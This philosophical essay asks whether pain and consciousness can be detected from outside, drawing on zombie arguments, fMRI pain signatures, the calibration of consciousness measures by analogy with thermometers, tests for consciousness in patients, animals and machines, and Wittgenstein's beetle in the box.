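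The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* uses "conceivable" for anything that nobody can rule out by reasoning alone. Water without hydrogen is conceivable in that sense, because chemists had to discover what water is made of. But if water is H₂O, they are the same thing, so one cannot exist without the other. Identity theorists say the same about pain and whatever brain process it turns out to be.

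Saul Kripke, who did most to persuade philosophers that identities like this are necessary, thought the comparison fails for pain. In *Naming and Necessity*, he demands that identity theorists explain why pain and brain activity seem separable if they are not. There is a good explanation for heat. People who think they are imagining molecular motion without heat are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, which is possible because heat and the feeling of heat are different things. But pain is the same thing as the feeling of pain, so the same explanation doesn't work.

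Brian Loar offered another answer to Kripke. He argued that people recognise their own pain by having it but understand nerve cells through a theory, so no amount of reasoning leads from one concept to the other, and a zombie seems to make sense. Whether the two concepts pick out one property or two depends on the world. This is a good answer, though it shows only that the identity could be true.

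Keith Frankish turned the zombie argument against itself by describing anti-zombies, physical duplicates of us whose physical make-up alone makes them conscious. These seem conceivable too. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies and anti-zombies are both possible. But they share every physical fact, so if those facts are enough to make an anti-zombie conscious, they also make the zombie conscious, which contradicts the definition of a zombie. Anyone who accepts that both are conceivable must therefore deny that whatever is conceivable is possible. Chalmers's most promising reply is that anti-zombies are not really conceivable. That may be right, but it is hard to see why his sense of what is conceivable should count for more than Frankish's.

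Farah doesn't need to win this argument. If laws of nature tie brain states to experience, as Chalmers believes, a brain scan can be good evidence of pain in real patients, even if zombies could exist under different laws. The serious difficulty for her is finding out which brain state to look for.

### Which brain state is the pain?

Even if pain is necessarily identical to some brain process, that does not settle which process it is. An observer might be 99 percent sure that a scan shows activity in Joe's anterior cingulate cortex but only 60 percent sure that such activity is always pain. If the two doubts are independent, she can justifiably be about 59 percent sure that he is in pain (0.99 × 0.60), plus a little for the chance that he is in pain anyway. She can be as sure of the pain as of the activity only if she is already certain that the activity is pain. The scanner adds uncertainty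 because it measures blood flow, which Farah admits does not map perfectly onto nerve cell activity. The scan is therefore itself an indicator light for the brain state.

Hohwy (2011), in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, describes how researchers might come to accept that two apparently different things are the same. Chemists gather evidence that water and H₂O always occur together. They consider rival explanations, such as that one causes the other or that something else causes both. But neither comes before the other, and intervening on one always goes with changes in the other. Identity explains the evidence best, and it helps to explain other facts, such as why water expands when it freezes. Hohwy argues that neuroscientists could reason in the same way from a correlation between pain and a brain process to the conclusion that they are identical.

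To link pain to a brain state, scientists have to know when someone is in pain. Hohwy imagines a scientist called Baker who has never been in pain and relies on what other people report. Someone then suggests that these reports might be vacant, meaning that people make them without having the experience they describe. Baker cannot rule this out by collecting more reports, since he now doubts the reports themselves. He has to feel pain himself, find that his own reports of it are reliable, and infer that other people's are too because they resemble him. This is the argument from analogy, which Farah wanted to improve on.

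Hohwy thinks this is an ordinary gap in the evidence, the kind a second method can close, just as an electron microscope can settle doubts about an optical one. But both microscopes can examine the same specimen, while Baker can introspect only on his own experience. Hohwy concedes that the analogy is little help for creatures built very differently from Baker.

Farah acknowledges that she relies on reports, saying that matching brain states to experiences is a solvable problem for anyone who accepts what healthy people say about their experiences. Sceptics could verify a few findings by being scanned themselves, but not the whole of neuroscience. She also warns against taking any sophisticated brain response as a sign of experience, because "cognition is not the same as consciousness". Researchers first have to compare conscious and unconscious processing in healthy people, then look for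 the difference in a damaged brain.

Rats cannot report what they feel, so Farah turns to an experiment that gave them a choice. Rats prefer the dark, but here they received electric shocks to their feet in the dark area. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex pulled their feet away from a shock just as other rats did, which suggests that they still felt it. But they were more willing to put up with shocks to stay in the dark, as though they minded them less, like a patient on morphine. Farah concludes that the region does a similar job in rats and people. She admits that this evidence is behavioural, and that her appeal to the brain was meant to replace behavioural evidence. Still, because bats also have an anterior cingulate cortex, she suggests that being a bat with an injured toe is more like being a person with an injured toe and no pain relief than like being one on morphine.

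Brain measures based on people's reports can still improve on those reports. A measure built from a thousand honest reports might expose a false one, or detect pain in someone who cannot speak. That would achieve much of what Farah wanted, but only if researchers have found the right measure, and her own example has fared badly.

### The anterior cingulate cortex without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain because mutations in a gene called *SCN9A* disable a sodium channel that certain nerves outside the brain need to signal injury. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* describes three such people, who since childhood had broken bones without pain. Pinpricks did not hurt them, but they detected light pressure and vibration normally.

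Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, scanned two people with these mutations and four healthy people of similar age. The "pain matrix" is a set of brain regions that reliably respond when something hurts, including the anterior cingulate cortex, the thalamus and the insula. The researchers mapped it by combining 139 earlier studies. They then pressed a tip 0.2 mm wide into the back of each volunteer's right hand for a second, 24 times. Both groups rated the sensation about equally strong, at 4.6 out of 10 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the others. The healthy volunteers all found it painful, rating the pain 3.2 out of 10 on average, while the pain-free pair felt no pain. But the pain matrix responded in both of them, including the anterior cingulate cortex, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' brain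 responses.

With six people in the study, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups responded equally. Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* reports a related objection from the neuroscientist Tor Wager, who said that the researchers had not isolated the pain-related activity in the healthy volunteers. He would have measured how their brain activity rose as the stimulus became more painful, then compared that with the pain-free pair. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the brains responded identically. The problem for Farah's example doesn't depend on that claim, however, because the region was active in two people who felt no pain. Other researchers had already found similar activity in healthy people after painful and painless stimuli, so the regions may respond to anything that grabs attention.

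The region also seems unnecessary for pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient with widespread damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, insula and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient still felt pain and suffered from it, sometimes excessively, judging by their words, facial expressions, cries, withdrawal and automatic bodily reactions.

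These results show how much Farah's principle leaves open, but they do not refute it. She called her candidate a working hypothesis and expected future research to revise some of these hypotheses. The mistake has had consequences outside philosophy. According to *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, researchers had inferred from pain matrix activity that minimally conscious patients can feel pain.

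The results also show which evidence researchers trust when brain activity and self-report conflict. Two people had the brain activity but said that nothing hurt. Salomons and colleagues concluded that the activity was not specific to pain, rather than that the two people were in pain without knowing it. If brain activity were the better evidence, as Farah argued, the second possibility would at least have been worth considering.

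### How well pain signatures work

Wager thinks the mistake is to look at whole regions. Attention, memory and pain can all activate the same region, but the pattern of activity within and across regions may still differ. Wager et al. (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, used machine learning in four studies with 114 participants to find such a pattern. *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* explains how researchers apply it. The signature assigns a weight to each small cube of tissue in the pain-related regions, positive where more activity predicts more pain and negative where it predicts less. For a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each cube by its weight and add up the results:

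score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the activity in a cube and w is its weight. The weights came from data on 20 healthy people who felt heat on the forearm. Salomons and colleagues measured how strongly regions responded, not this weighted score, so their result is not direct evidence against the score.

The signature does very well on the task researchers designed it for. According to *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain*, it distinguishes pain from harmless warmth, the anticipation of pain and the memory of pain with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94 percent. It therefore misses at most 6 percent of the painful cases and wrongly flags at most 6 percent of the others. The opioid remifentanil also suppresses it, as a painkiller should if the signature tracks pain.

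Placebos are a harder test. People given a placebo report less pain, but Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos have only very small effects on the signature. They concluded that placebos work through brain mechanisms largely separate from the processing of signals from the body. If so, the signature mostly tracks those signals, and how much a person hurts can change while the signature stays almost the same. Alternatively, placebos might change what people say more than what they feel, in which case the signature is more accurate than the reports. The score alone is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires a prior view about how far to trust the reports.

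Pain signatures also differ depending on what researchers train them to predict. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that earlier signatures could not predict how much pain people showed on their faces. A new signature trained on facial expressions could, and it overlapped very little with the earlier ones. Scientists who want the signature of pain itself therefore have to decide which outward sign of pain to train it to match.

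Differences in pain sensitivity between people are harder to predict than whether someone feels pain or warmth. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, used fMRI scans of 1,046 people from six datasets. Among 399 people who received laser pulses of the same energy, average ratings ran from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. Painful, tactile, auditory and visual stimuli activated largely the same areas, as critics of the pain matrix would expect. But the areas whose activity tracked sensitivity to pain overlapped very little with those that tracked sensitivity to sounds or lights. Their model's predictions of pain sensitivity had correlations of 0.20 to 0.56 across datasets, which means they accounted for 4 to 31 percent of the variation. For the relief that people got from treatments, the correlations were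 0.17 to 0.25, or about 3 to 6 percent of the variation.

Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, had less success with EEG. They gave 161 healthy people 80 laser pulses each, repeated the session about four weeks later, and tested the results on another 111 people. They adjusted for the energy of the pulses to study differences in pain that the stimulus did not explain. Brain responses accounted for 14 to 17 percent of the variation in pain between people. This pattern held up when the same people returned but predicted nothing in the new group. The patterns behind one person's changes in pain from pulse to pulse did carry over to the new group, but accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation. Brain responses accounted for more of the variation from one session to the next, at 25 to 27 percent. EEG is therefore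 better at detecting changes in one person's pain than at comparing pain between people.

A pain measure would be most useful to doctors for patients with chronic pain, who may have no visible injury. *Research progress and clinical application of biomarkers in neuropathic pain* reports that one signature distinguished people with chronic low back pain from healthy people with 71 percent accuracy in one dataset and 73 percent in another. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* reports weaker results for signatures of fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue syndrome and widespread pain. Given one person with the condition and one without, these signatures would score the person with the condition higher about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

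Tim Salomons told Scientific American that the most dangerous use of brain imaging would be to rule out that someone is in pain. A doctor who took Farah's example literally and looked for pain in the anterior cingulate cortex might have told the patient with the damaged brain that they were not in pain.

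## The case that consciousness can be measured indirectly

Salomons and colleagues believed the two volunteers who said that nothing hurt, despite their brain scans. In doing so, they assumed that people can usually tell whether they are in pain. Chalmers (1998) argued in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that all research on consciousness depends on assumptions of this kind.

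### The missing meter

By 1996 scientists had proposed so many neural correlates of consciousness that Chalmers compared them to a zoo. He listed twenty, including brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second, the anterior cingulate system and quantum effects in the tiny tubes inside cells. A consciousness meter would make it easy to choose among them. Researchers would point it at a volunteer while recording the brain, and note which processes came and went with the experience. He thought that, in principle, nobody could have such a meter.

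Researchers rely on bridging principles to infer consciousness from brain activity. Chalmers called these principles pre-experimental because experiments show only what a brain does, so researchers have to supply the principles themselves. They choose them partly by reflecting on what should count as a conscious process and partly by attending to their own experience.

The most common principle for inferring consciousness from outside is verbal report, which holds that if a woman says she sees a table, she is conscious of the table. A philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences, would say the same. But hardly anyone believes that the people around them are zombies, so the principle is a fairly safe assumption. People experience far more than they mention, so Chalmers widened the principle to cover anything a person could directly report.

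Even the wider principle leaves out creatures without language. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis studied monkeys by showing a different picture to each eye. People in this situation see one picture for a while, then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. Logothetis trained the monkeys to press bars to indicate which picture they saw. Chalmers thought this was persuasive only because a monkey can use what it sees in many ways. If it could press a bar when a red light came on but do nothing else with the information, most people would suspect an unconscious reflex. He therefore proposed global availability as the test: information is conscious when it is directly available to control many kinds of behaviour, including speech. With that principle, the search for a neural correlate has three steps:

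1. Consciousness goes with global availability. This is the bridging principle.
2. Global availability goes with some neural process N. Experiments establish this.
3. So consciousness goes with N.

Only step 2 is experimental. Someone who thinks that people experience things they cannot report or act on will reject step 1, and no discovery about N will change their mind. The method also determines in advance what type of thing the correlate will be, because researchers who look for whatever goes with global availability will find the brain's machinery for global availability. Chalmers accepted this and thought it helped explain the zoo. Vision and hearing may make information available through separate mechanisms, and scientists can describe one mechanism at several levels, so several of the twenty proposals may be right. He did not think any of them would explain why availability comes with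 experience, since step 1 assumes the connection.

He also said that researchers cannot refine bridging principles by experiment, because they have no independent access to other people's experience. This is close to what Kleiner and Hartmann later proved for theories that obey closure. But Chalmers said in the same talk that the principles may change in practice as research goes on. If so, other measurements that people have improved without independent access to what they were measuring may be a useful guide.

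### How thermometers became better than hands

Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch and could not check touch against the true temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang has described how they nevertheless built instruments that correct the sense of touch, a process he calls epistemic iteration. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, retells the early part of this history, which had roughly four steps:

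1. Investigators noticed that fluid in a glass vessel expanded when its surroundings felt hotter. This gave them a thermoscope, which is a thermometer without a numbered scale.
2. In ordinary cases the thermoscope agreed with touch. They had some reason to trust touch in those cases, so they now had some reason to trust the thermoscope.
3. They found a case in which touch contradicts itself. A person who keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold water, then puts both in lukewarm water, finds that it feels cold to one hand and hot to the other. The same water cannot be both, so touch is wrong here, and nobody needs a better instrument to know it.
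4. The thermoscope gave one reading for the lukewarm water. It was therefore as good as touch where touch was reliable, and better where touch was not.

From then on, people could trust the instrument over their hands when the two differed, and could use it on boiling water, which nobody can safely touch. Improving it took much longer. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Jean-André De Luc and Henri Victor Regnault compared air, mercury and alcohol thermometers, and had to consider whether old Languedoc wine was more reliable than brandy and whether the type of glass mattered.

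Michel uses this history against philosophers who think nobody can calibrate measures of consciousness, meaning check their reliability and correct them. Elizabeth Irvine argued that calibration requires at least two ways of detecting the same thing, but researchers treat introspection as the only valid way to detect experience. Alvin Goldman argued that a brain measure that correlates with people's reports can validate them only if the measure is accurate, which only reports could establish. Michel replies that this is a fallacy, because investigators calibrated the thermoscope against touch while knowing that touch was often inaccurate.

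In the experiments he has in mind, a screen flashes a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, which is a second image that makes the first one harder to see. The volunteer presses one button to say which shape it was and another to say whether she saw it or guessed, and does this about two thousand times. Researchers summarise her answers about the shapes in a number called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well she can tell the two apart. For someone who favours neither answer and gets a proportion p right,

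d′ = 2z(p),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest proportion p of a normal distribution. Pure guessing (p = 0.5) gives a d′ of 0, 75 percent correct gives about 1.35, and 95 percent gives about 3.3.

Michel starts from two principles that he thinks hold in most cases. The first is that the better someone sees something, the more likely she is to be conscious of it, so d′ is a rough guide to experience. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, so their reports are a rough guide too. The first principle explains why researchers use d′ rather than a measure unrelated to seeing, though it may look trivial.

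The two guides conflict in blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess which letter a researcher has shown there, they can be right up to 90 percent of the time. If people can usually tell what they experience, d′ is probably misleading in these patients. A procedure based on reports that agrees with d′ in ordinary cases and also gives a sensible answer in blindsight is then the better measure. Michel says that nothing about consciousness prevents researchers from doing this work, but not that they have finished it.

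### Three measures and one disagreement

Suppose a researcher tests volunteers under four conditions. In each, she records how often they say they saw a shape and how often they identify it correctly, and she calculates an index from 0 to 1 from recordings of their brains. She gets these hypothetical results.

| On the screen | "Seen" | Correct | Brain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright shape for half a second | 98% | 99% | 0.90 |
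| Faint shape for half a second | 60% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Shape too faint to make out | 2% | 51% | 0.05 |
| Bright shape, very brief, then a mask | 4% | 75% | 0.10 |

If volunteers always identify the shapes they see and guess blindly at the rest, and they say "seen" on a proportion s of trials, their accuracy should be

s + (1 − s)/2.

This holds in the first three conditions, where the brain index also rises and falls with the reports. In the masked condition, the formula predicts 52 percent, but volunteers score 75 percent. They must be using information about shapes they say they did not see.

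The researcher might revise her assumption that accuracy is a sign of experience. Since people can usually tell what they experience, and the brain index was also low, she would then conclude that the volunteers processed the masked shapes without experiencing them.

She might revise the reports instead. People who are unsure tend to answer "not seen" (see the section on when decoded content and reported experience differ), so the volunteers may have had experiences they thought too faint to call "seen". She can test this by letting them bet on their answers. If they bet more when they are right, they had some idea of what they saw.

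The brain index could also be misleading. It may depend on how long a shape stays on the screen, and so be low for any brief shape, seen or not. To test this, she can show the brief shape without the mask, so that volunteers see it easily. If the index is still low, its agreement with the reports was a coincidence. How she built the index also matters. If she used the very bright and very faint shapes, for which report and accuracy agree, its reading in the masked condition is new evidence. If she sorted trials into seen and unseen, the index was likely to match the reports from the start.

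Suppose the volunteers bet at random and the index is high for brief shapes without a mask. She then has good reason to say that people did not experience the masked shapes. Someone who trusts accuracy more than reports can still hold that the volunteers had a faint experience they could neither describe nor bet on. More tests of this type will not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much weight each of Michel's principles deserves.

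Betting also needs calibration, which Stephen Fleming and Ray Dolan worked on in 2010. Their volunteers judged whether a masked string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p on being right. People tend to dislike losing money more than they like winning it, so they might make the small bet even when they had seen the word. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor who weighs gains and losses equally would behave at each level of accuracy, and did the same for one who weighs losses more heavily. The volunteers behaved like the bettor who weighs losses more heavily. Other researchers then designed bets in which nobody could lose money.

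Michel offers this as an answer to a second sceptical argument, that introspection, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has called "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", is too complicated for anyone to model. Researchers need to model only the errors that push results in one direction, because random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, largely cancel out over many trials and volunteers. However, they can then no longer say whether a volunteer consciously saw any particular shape.

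This is a good defence of the measuring procedures, but it gives less support to the bridging principle. Fleming and Dolan's model shows how well bets reflect the information behind a volunteer's judgement, but not whether she experienced that information. Calibration made bets a better measure of confidence, but researchers still have to assume that confidence accompanies experience. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, an earlier paper on a scale for rating how clearly one sees something, Michel called this the problem of coordination: knowing whether a procedure measures what people intend it to measure.

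Several measures together can sometimes outweigh a person's report. People who report vivid mental images behave differently from people with aphantasia, who report having none. If people in the first group imagine a picture, they are more likely to see it when researchers then show it to one eye and a different picture to the other. Imagining a picture also affects the size of their pupils, and frightening stories scare them more. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, suggests that if someone reports vivid images but shows none of these effects, the best explanation may be that the report is wrong. The grounds for doubting such a report come entirely from other people's reports, just as the grounds for doubting the hand in the lukewarm water came partly from other uses of touch.

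### Three ways to validate a test

So far the volunteers have been awake and healthy, and the question has been what they were conscious of. The doctors who examined Kate Bainbridge needed to know whether she was conscious at all. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) examines tests that aim to answer that question. Adrian Owen and David Menon, who scanned Kate, are among its thirteen co-authors.

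The sensitivity of such a test (how few conscious subjects fail it) and its specificity (how few unconscious subjects pass it) depend on whom researchers test. A brain-injured patient who follows spoken commands is almost certainly conscious, so following commands is a highly specific test in patients. It is not very sensitive, because a conscious patient may be deaf or unable to understand the commands. Bayne and colleagues think the test may be sensitive but not very specific in some AI systems, since a machine might follow commands without being conscious.

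There are at least three ways to justify a test for consciousness. The simplest is to show that it is a version of a test people already accept. If a patient who moves her hand on request counts as conscious, so should a patient who cannot move but whose brain activity shows that she is imagining a movement on request, as some patients can (see the section on patients who cannot respond). This works well for patients, but it assumes that the accepted test is valid and gives no reason to apply it to anything very different from them.

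Another way is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness, but there are many theories to choose from. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite one review that found more than 200 approaches and another that found that only 15 percent of experiments on the theories challenged one. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) argues that the theories are unlikely to converge, since a review of 29 of them found that each had its own working definition of consciousness.

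Choosing one theory might not help much either. According to global workspace theory, a person is conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Information also spreads widely through a garden snail's nervous system. McKilliam uses this example, which comes from Schwitzgebel, to show that the theory as it stands does not settle whether a snail has the right kind of workspace. Relying on a theory is also circular, because researchers need tests of consciousness to find out which theory is true.

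Bayne and colleagues prefer an approach modelled on how thermometers were developed. It treats consciousness as a natural kind, a category like water or heat whose members share an underlying nature. Researchers begin with ordinary signs of consciousness, such as people's reports of their experience, look for measures that correlate, and revise both the signs and the measures as they learn more. They start with healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody disputes, then move to people who are similar in most respects, and only later to less familiar cases.

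One of their diagrams illustrates this with five imaginary tests. Tests 1 to 4 agree with one another in healthy adults, on whom test 5 cannot be used. Researchers then try all five on three neighbouring groups. Tests 2 and 4 agree with each other in all three groups, while test 1 agrees with them in two, test 3 in the remaining one and test 5 in none. Researchers should therefore rely most on tests 2 and 4 when they move on to more distant groups, and should become less sure of test 3 even in healthy adults.

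Agreement like this is good evidence that tests 2 and 4 measure the same thing, but weaker evidence that they measure experience. Two tests might agree because both depend on the patient being able to hear, or on the cortex being in good condition. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that it will often be hard to tell whether a test tracks consciousness or something related, such as the ability to report.

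When tests disagree about a patient, a doctor can weigh the results by how reliable each test is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of conscious patients and 2 percent of unconscious ones pass a test of imagining things on request, and that 50 percent of conscious patients and 20 percent of unconscious ones pass a test of following a story. The doctor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her patient is conscious, and the patient passes the imagery test but fails the story test. If the tests err independently, this result has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 in a conscious patient and 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 in an unconscious one. The result is about nine times as likely if the patient is conscious, so the doctor should raise her estimate to about 70 percent. If the patient had failed the imagery test and passed the story test, the estimate would rise only to about 31 percent.

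The calculation depends on the 2 percent rate at which unconscious patients pass. Measuring that rate requires finding patients who are definitely unconscious.

### Where the comparison with temperature weakens

In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, Browning and Veit (2020) think this difficulty is more serious than researchers realise. To validate a sign of consciousness, researchers have to find it in conscious beings and find it missing in unconscious beings, but they cannot identify unconscious beings without already having a valid sign. In practice, they instead compare what people do consciously with what the same people do unconsciously.

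Trace conditioning is one proposed indirect test for consciousness. A person hears a tone and, after a short gap, feels a puff of air in the eye. After enough repetitions, she blinks at the tone alone. When there is a gap, people seem to learn this only if they are aware of the tone, so some researchers treat an animal's ability to learn across the gap as a sign that it is conscious.

Browning and Veit object that the experiment compares conscious and unconscious processes within a conscious person. It shows that the unconscious parts of a human brain cannot do this learning, which leaves open whether a creature with no experience at all could do it by other means. They liken the mistake to looking for the signs of life by comparing living animals with dead ones. Living animals differ from dead ones in not decomposing, but rocks do not decompose either.

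Even unconscious driving could be evidence that the driver is a conscious being. People sometimes drive home without remembering any of the journey, which suggests that complex behaviour does not require consciousness. But they may be able to do this only because they once learned to drive consciously, and a being that had never been conscious might be unable to do it.

Michel has since attacked the same signs on different grounds. According to the abstract that Rutgers (2025) published for a talk he gave there in December, most of the experiments show only that a function fails when the brain receives a poor signal. Masks and faint images may stop people from seeing a stimulus even unconsciously. By the same reasoning, a researcher who asked volunteers to close their eyes would wrongly conclude that every visual task requires consciousness.

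Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, agrees with most of this but not with the proposed remedy, which is to compare conscious and unconscious vision only where people discriminate the stimulus equally well. He compares the remedy to asking whether height helps in basketball while holding bone length fixed. A researcher could do this by comparing the same players in the morning and at night, when they are a centimetre or two shorter, but that would remove nearly all of the height difference she wanted to study. If global workspace theory is true, being able to discriminate a stimulus may be part of being conscious of it, much as bone length is part of height.

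In the comments, Michel replied that the gap between discrimination and reported experience is sometimes very large, unlike the gap between height and bone length. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who recommends the same remedy, pointed to blindsight patients who get 80 or 90 percent of answers right while denying that they see anything. These are strong reasons to think that discrimination and experience are different things, but only for someone who believes the patients, so the dispute is again about how much weight to give to report.

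A reader of the history of thermometers might expect such disagreements to fade with time, since investigators who began with different ideas about heat ended up with the same temperature scale. McKilliam uses a method from calculus, a comparison he credits to Chang, to explain why this may not happen with consciousness. Newton's method finds a value of x at which a function f(x) equals zero by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it:

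xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ),

where f′ is the slope of f. Take f(x) = x² − 2, which is zero at about 1.414 and also at about −1.414. Someone who starts at 1 gets 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Someone who starts at −1 gets −1.5, then −1.417, then −1.414. Both follow the rule correctly and become more precise at every step, and they never agree.

Refining measurements of temperature led to a single quantity, but the brain has several real processes that might be consciousness, including global availability, self-monitoring and perceptual processing. Researchers who start by trusting reports may refine their measures until they track global availability or self-monitoring, while those who start by trusting accuracy may end up tracking perceptual processing. The philosopher Ian Phillips, who first raised this problem, thinks that blindsight patients have poor but conscious vision. McKilliam suspects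 that researchers agree more than they seem to about starting from introspection, but calls this speculative.

The comparison with temperature therefore partly holds. In both cases, researchers can improve a measure without independent access to the thing measured. In consciousness research, they can find out that a bet is distorted, that a brain index tracks duration, or that someone is wrong about their own mental images. But the investigators of heat found that touch contradicted itself, so they could reject touch as a measure without favouring any theory. In blindsight, two usually reliable signs conflict with each other, and researchers have to decide which to trust.

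*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (Salom, 2020) presents a "no-go theorem" about consciousness, but the measurement problem in its title is the one in quantum mechanics, not the problem of measuring consciousness. Salom argues that a brain working purely by classical physics could have no more power to produce experience than writing down a certain long number. He thinks the most likely conclusion is that classical physics is not enough to account for consciousness. Researchers can still compare people's reports with their accuracy, just as people could compare thermometers while unsure what heat was. The argument matters more for tests that look only at what a system does. If writing out digits could match a brain in every respect that such a test examines, the test would count the writing as conscious. People who find that absurd will either conclude that experience depends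 on more than function or look for a mistake in one of Salom's steps, as he invites them to do.

### Infants, animals, organoids and machines

Thermometers also came to measure temperatures far beyond what anyone could judge by touch. A mercury thermometer is useless above mercury's boiling point, but physicists can check another instrument against it at lower temperatures, where both work, and then use the new one alone. Extending tests of consciousness from adults to other beings requires the same type of overlap, which shrinks quickly. Brain-injured patients share nearly everything with healthy adults, and some, like Kate, recover and describe what they remember. Infants have human brains but cannot report, and Bayne and colleagues note that whether a newborn or an adult octopus is closer to a healthy adult depends on whether one compares ancestry or mental abilities. Browning and Veit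 are fairly comfortable applying human tests to animals, which share our ancestry and much of our biology, but less so for distant relatives such as insects. Brain organoids, clusters of nerve cells grown from stem cells, have the right type of cell but no body or behaviour, so only measures of their electrical activity could apply, and nobody knows what a positive result would mean. AI systems share neither ancestry nor anatomy with us. One proposed test looks for a system that comes to use concepts of inner experience on its own, but today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of such concepts. In October 2025 Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth still described a test that would work for infants, patients, animals, organoids and AI as a key future development, and in 2026 Schwitzgebel doubted that researchers would resolve the problems of method within the lifetimes of academics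 now working. Browning and Veit do not think anyone should wait for such a test before deciding how to treat these beings, and they recommend erring on the side of avoiding harm where there is some reason to think an animal or a machine is conscious.

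## The case that no hidden experience remains to be detected

Most of the arguments so far assume that a person's experience lies behind what she says and does, and that other people must work out from outside whether it is there. Some philosophers reject this assumption. If they are right, there is no hidden experience for a perfect record of the brain to leave out.

### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked this picture in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by imagining people who each have a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes could hold different things, constantly changing things, or nothing, without affecting how people talk about beetles. Wittgenstein concluded that if the word has a use among these people, it does not name the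 thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

Wittgenstein argued against the idea that each person learns what "pain" means by attending to a private object and naming it. If the word worked like that, the object would make no difference to anything people said to one another. Children learn the word from adults who see them fall over and cry, and Wittgenstein suggested that saying "it hurts" takes the place of crying instead of describing something hidden. He did not deny that pain exists, and wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

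Wittgenstein's beetle example also counts against Mill's argument from analogy. Mill assumed that he knew from his own case what feelings were, and asked only whether others had them too.

This argument is about what words mean, and it doesn't show that the boxes are empty. A defender of the black-box view can agree that people learn the word "pain" in public and still insist that each of them feels something. But "experience" is a public word too, and if nothing in the box affects how people use it, she will struggle to explain what she means by saying that experience goes undetected. Her best answer is that her own toothache does not cancel out for her, and that she means the same sort of thing when she talks about yours. She may not be entitled to that last step, but that is the problem of other minds again, so the beetle argument does not refute her.

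### Seeing anger in a face

If a cry takes the place of a description, perhaps a listener doesn't need to infer the pain from it. Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, illustrates the difference between inferring and seeing with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who finds pig-like marks on the ground outside a sty, and a few buckets of pig food, has evidence that there is a pig inside. That evidence is compatible with there being no pig. When the pig walks out, she no longer needs evidence, because she can see it. Mill in effect treated a friend's smile as evidence from which we infer a mind, while Duddington held that we know other minds directly, as she knows the pig is there once she sees it.

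Gomes argues that pretence raises no difficulty peculiar to minds. An actor can smile without being happy, which seems to show that we only ever see signs of happiness, never happiness itself. But people can also hallucinate pigs, and hardly anyone concludes from this that nobody ever sees one.

Privacy is a harder problem, since each person seems to be aware of her own anger in a way that nobody else is. Roelofs, in *Amodal Mind-Perception*, tries to accommodate this by comparing minds with the back of a coffee cup. Someone looking at the front of a cup sees it as part of a thing that also has a back. In the same way, people may see an angry face as one side of something whose other side only the angry person has in full view. This describes everyday life well, but anyone can turn a cup round to see its back, and Roelofs accepts that nobody can do the same with another person's anger. He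 also accepts that such perceptions can be false and require background knowledge.

Gomes thinks we ordinarily treat our knowledge of other minds as based on neither perception nor evidence, and suggests that it may rest on people's expressions in a distinctive way. Either way, the proposal helps least where doctors most need help. Kate Bainbridge was expressing pain when she cried out, but the nurses took the cry for a reflex. If they could have heard her pain directly, they failed to, and they couldn't have known from the cry alone that they had missed it. Nobody claims to see thirst directly in a brain scan that maps blood flow.

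### Taking people's word for how things seem

Daniel Dennett agreed that there was no sealed interior but did not rely on perceiving other minds. His method, which he called heterophenomenology (the study of how things appear to someone else), starts from what people say:

1. The researcher records the sounds a volunteer makes and the buttons she presses, and interprets them as statements of what she believes about her experience.
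2. He takes her word as final on how things seem to her, much as a reader takes Conan Doyle's word on what Sherlock Holmes did.
3. He does not assume that things are as they seem to her, or that they are not.
4. He looks for whatever in her brain and surroundings explains why she believes what she does, and finds out which of her beliefs are true.

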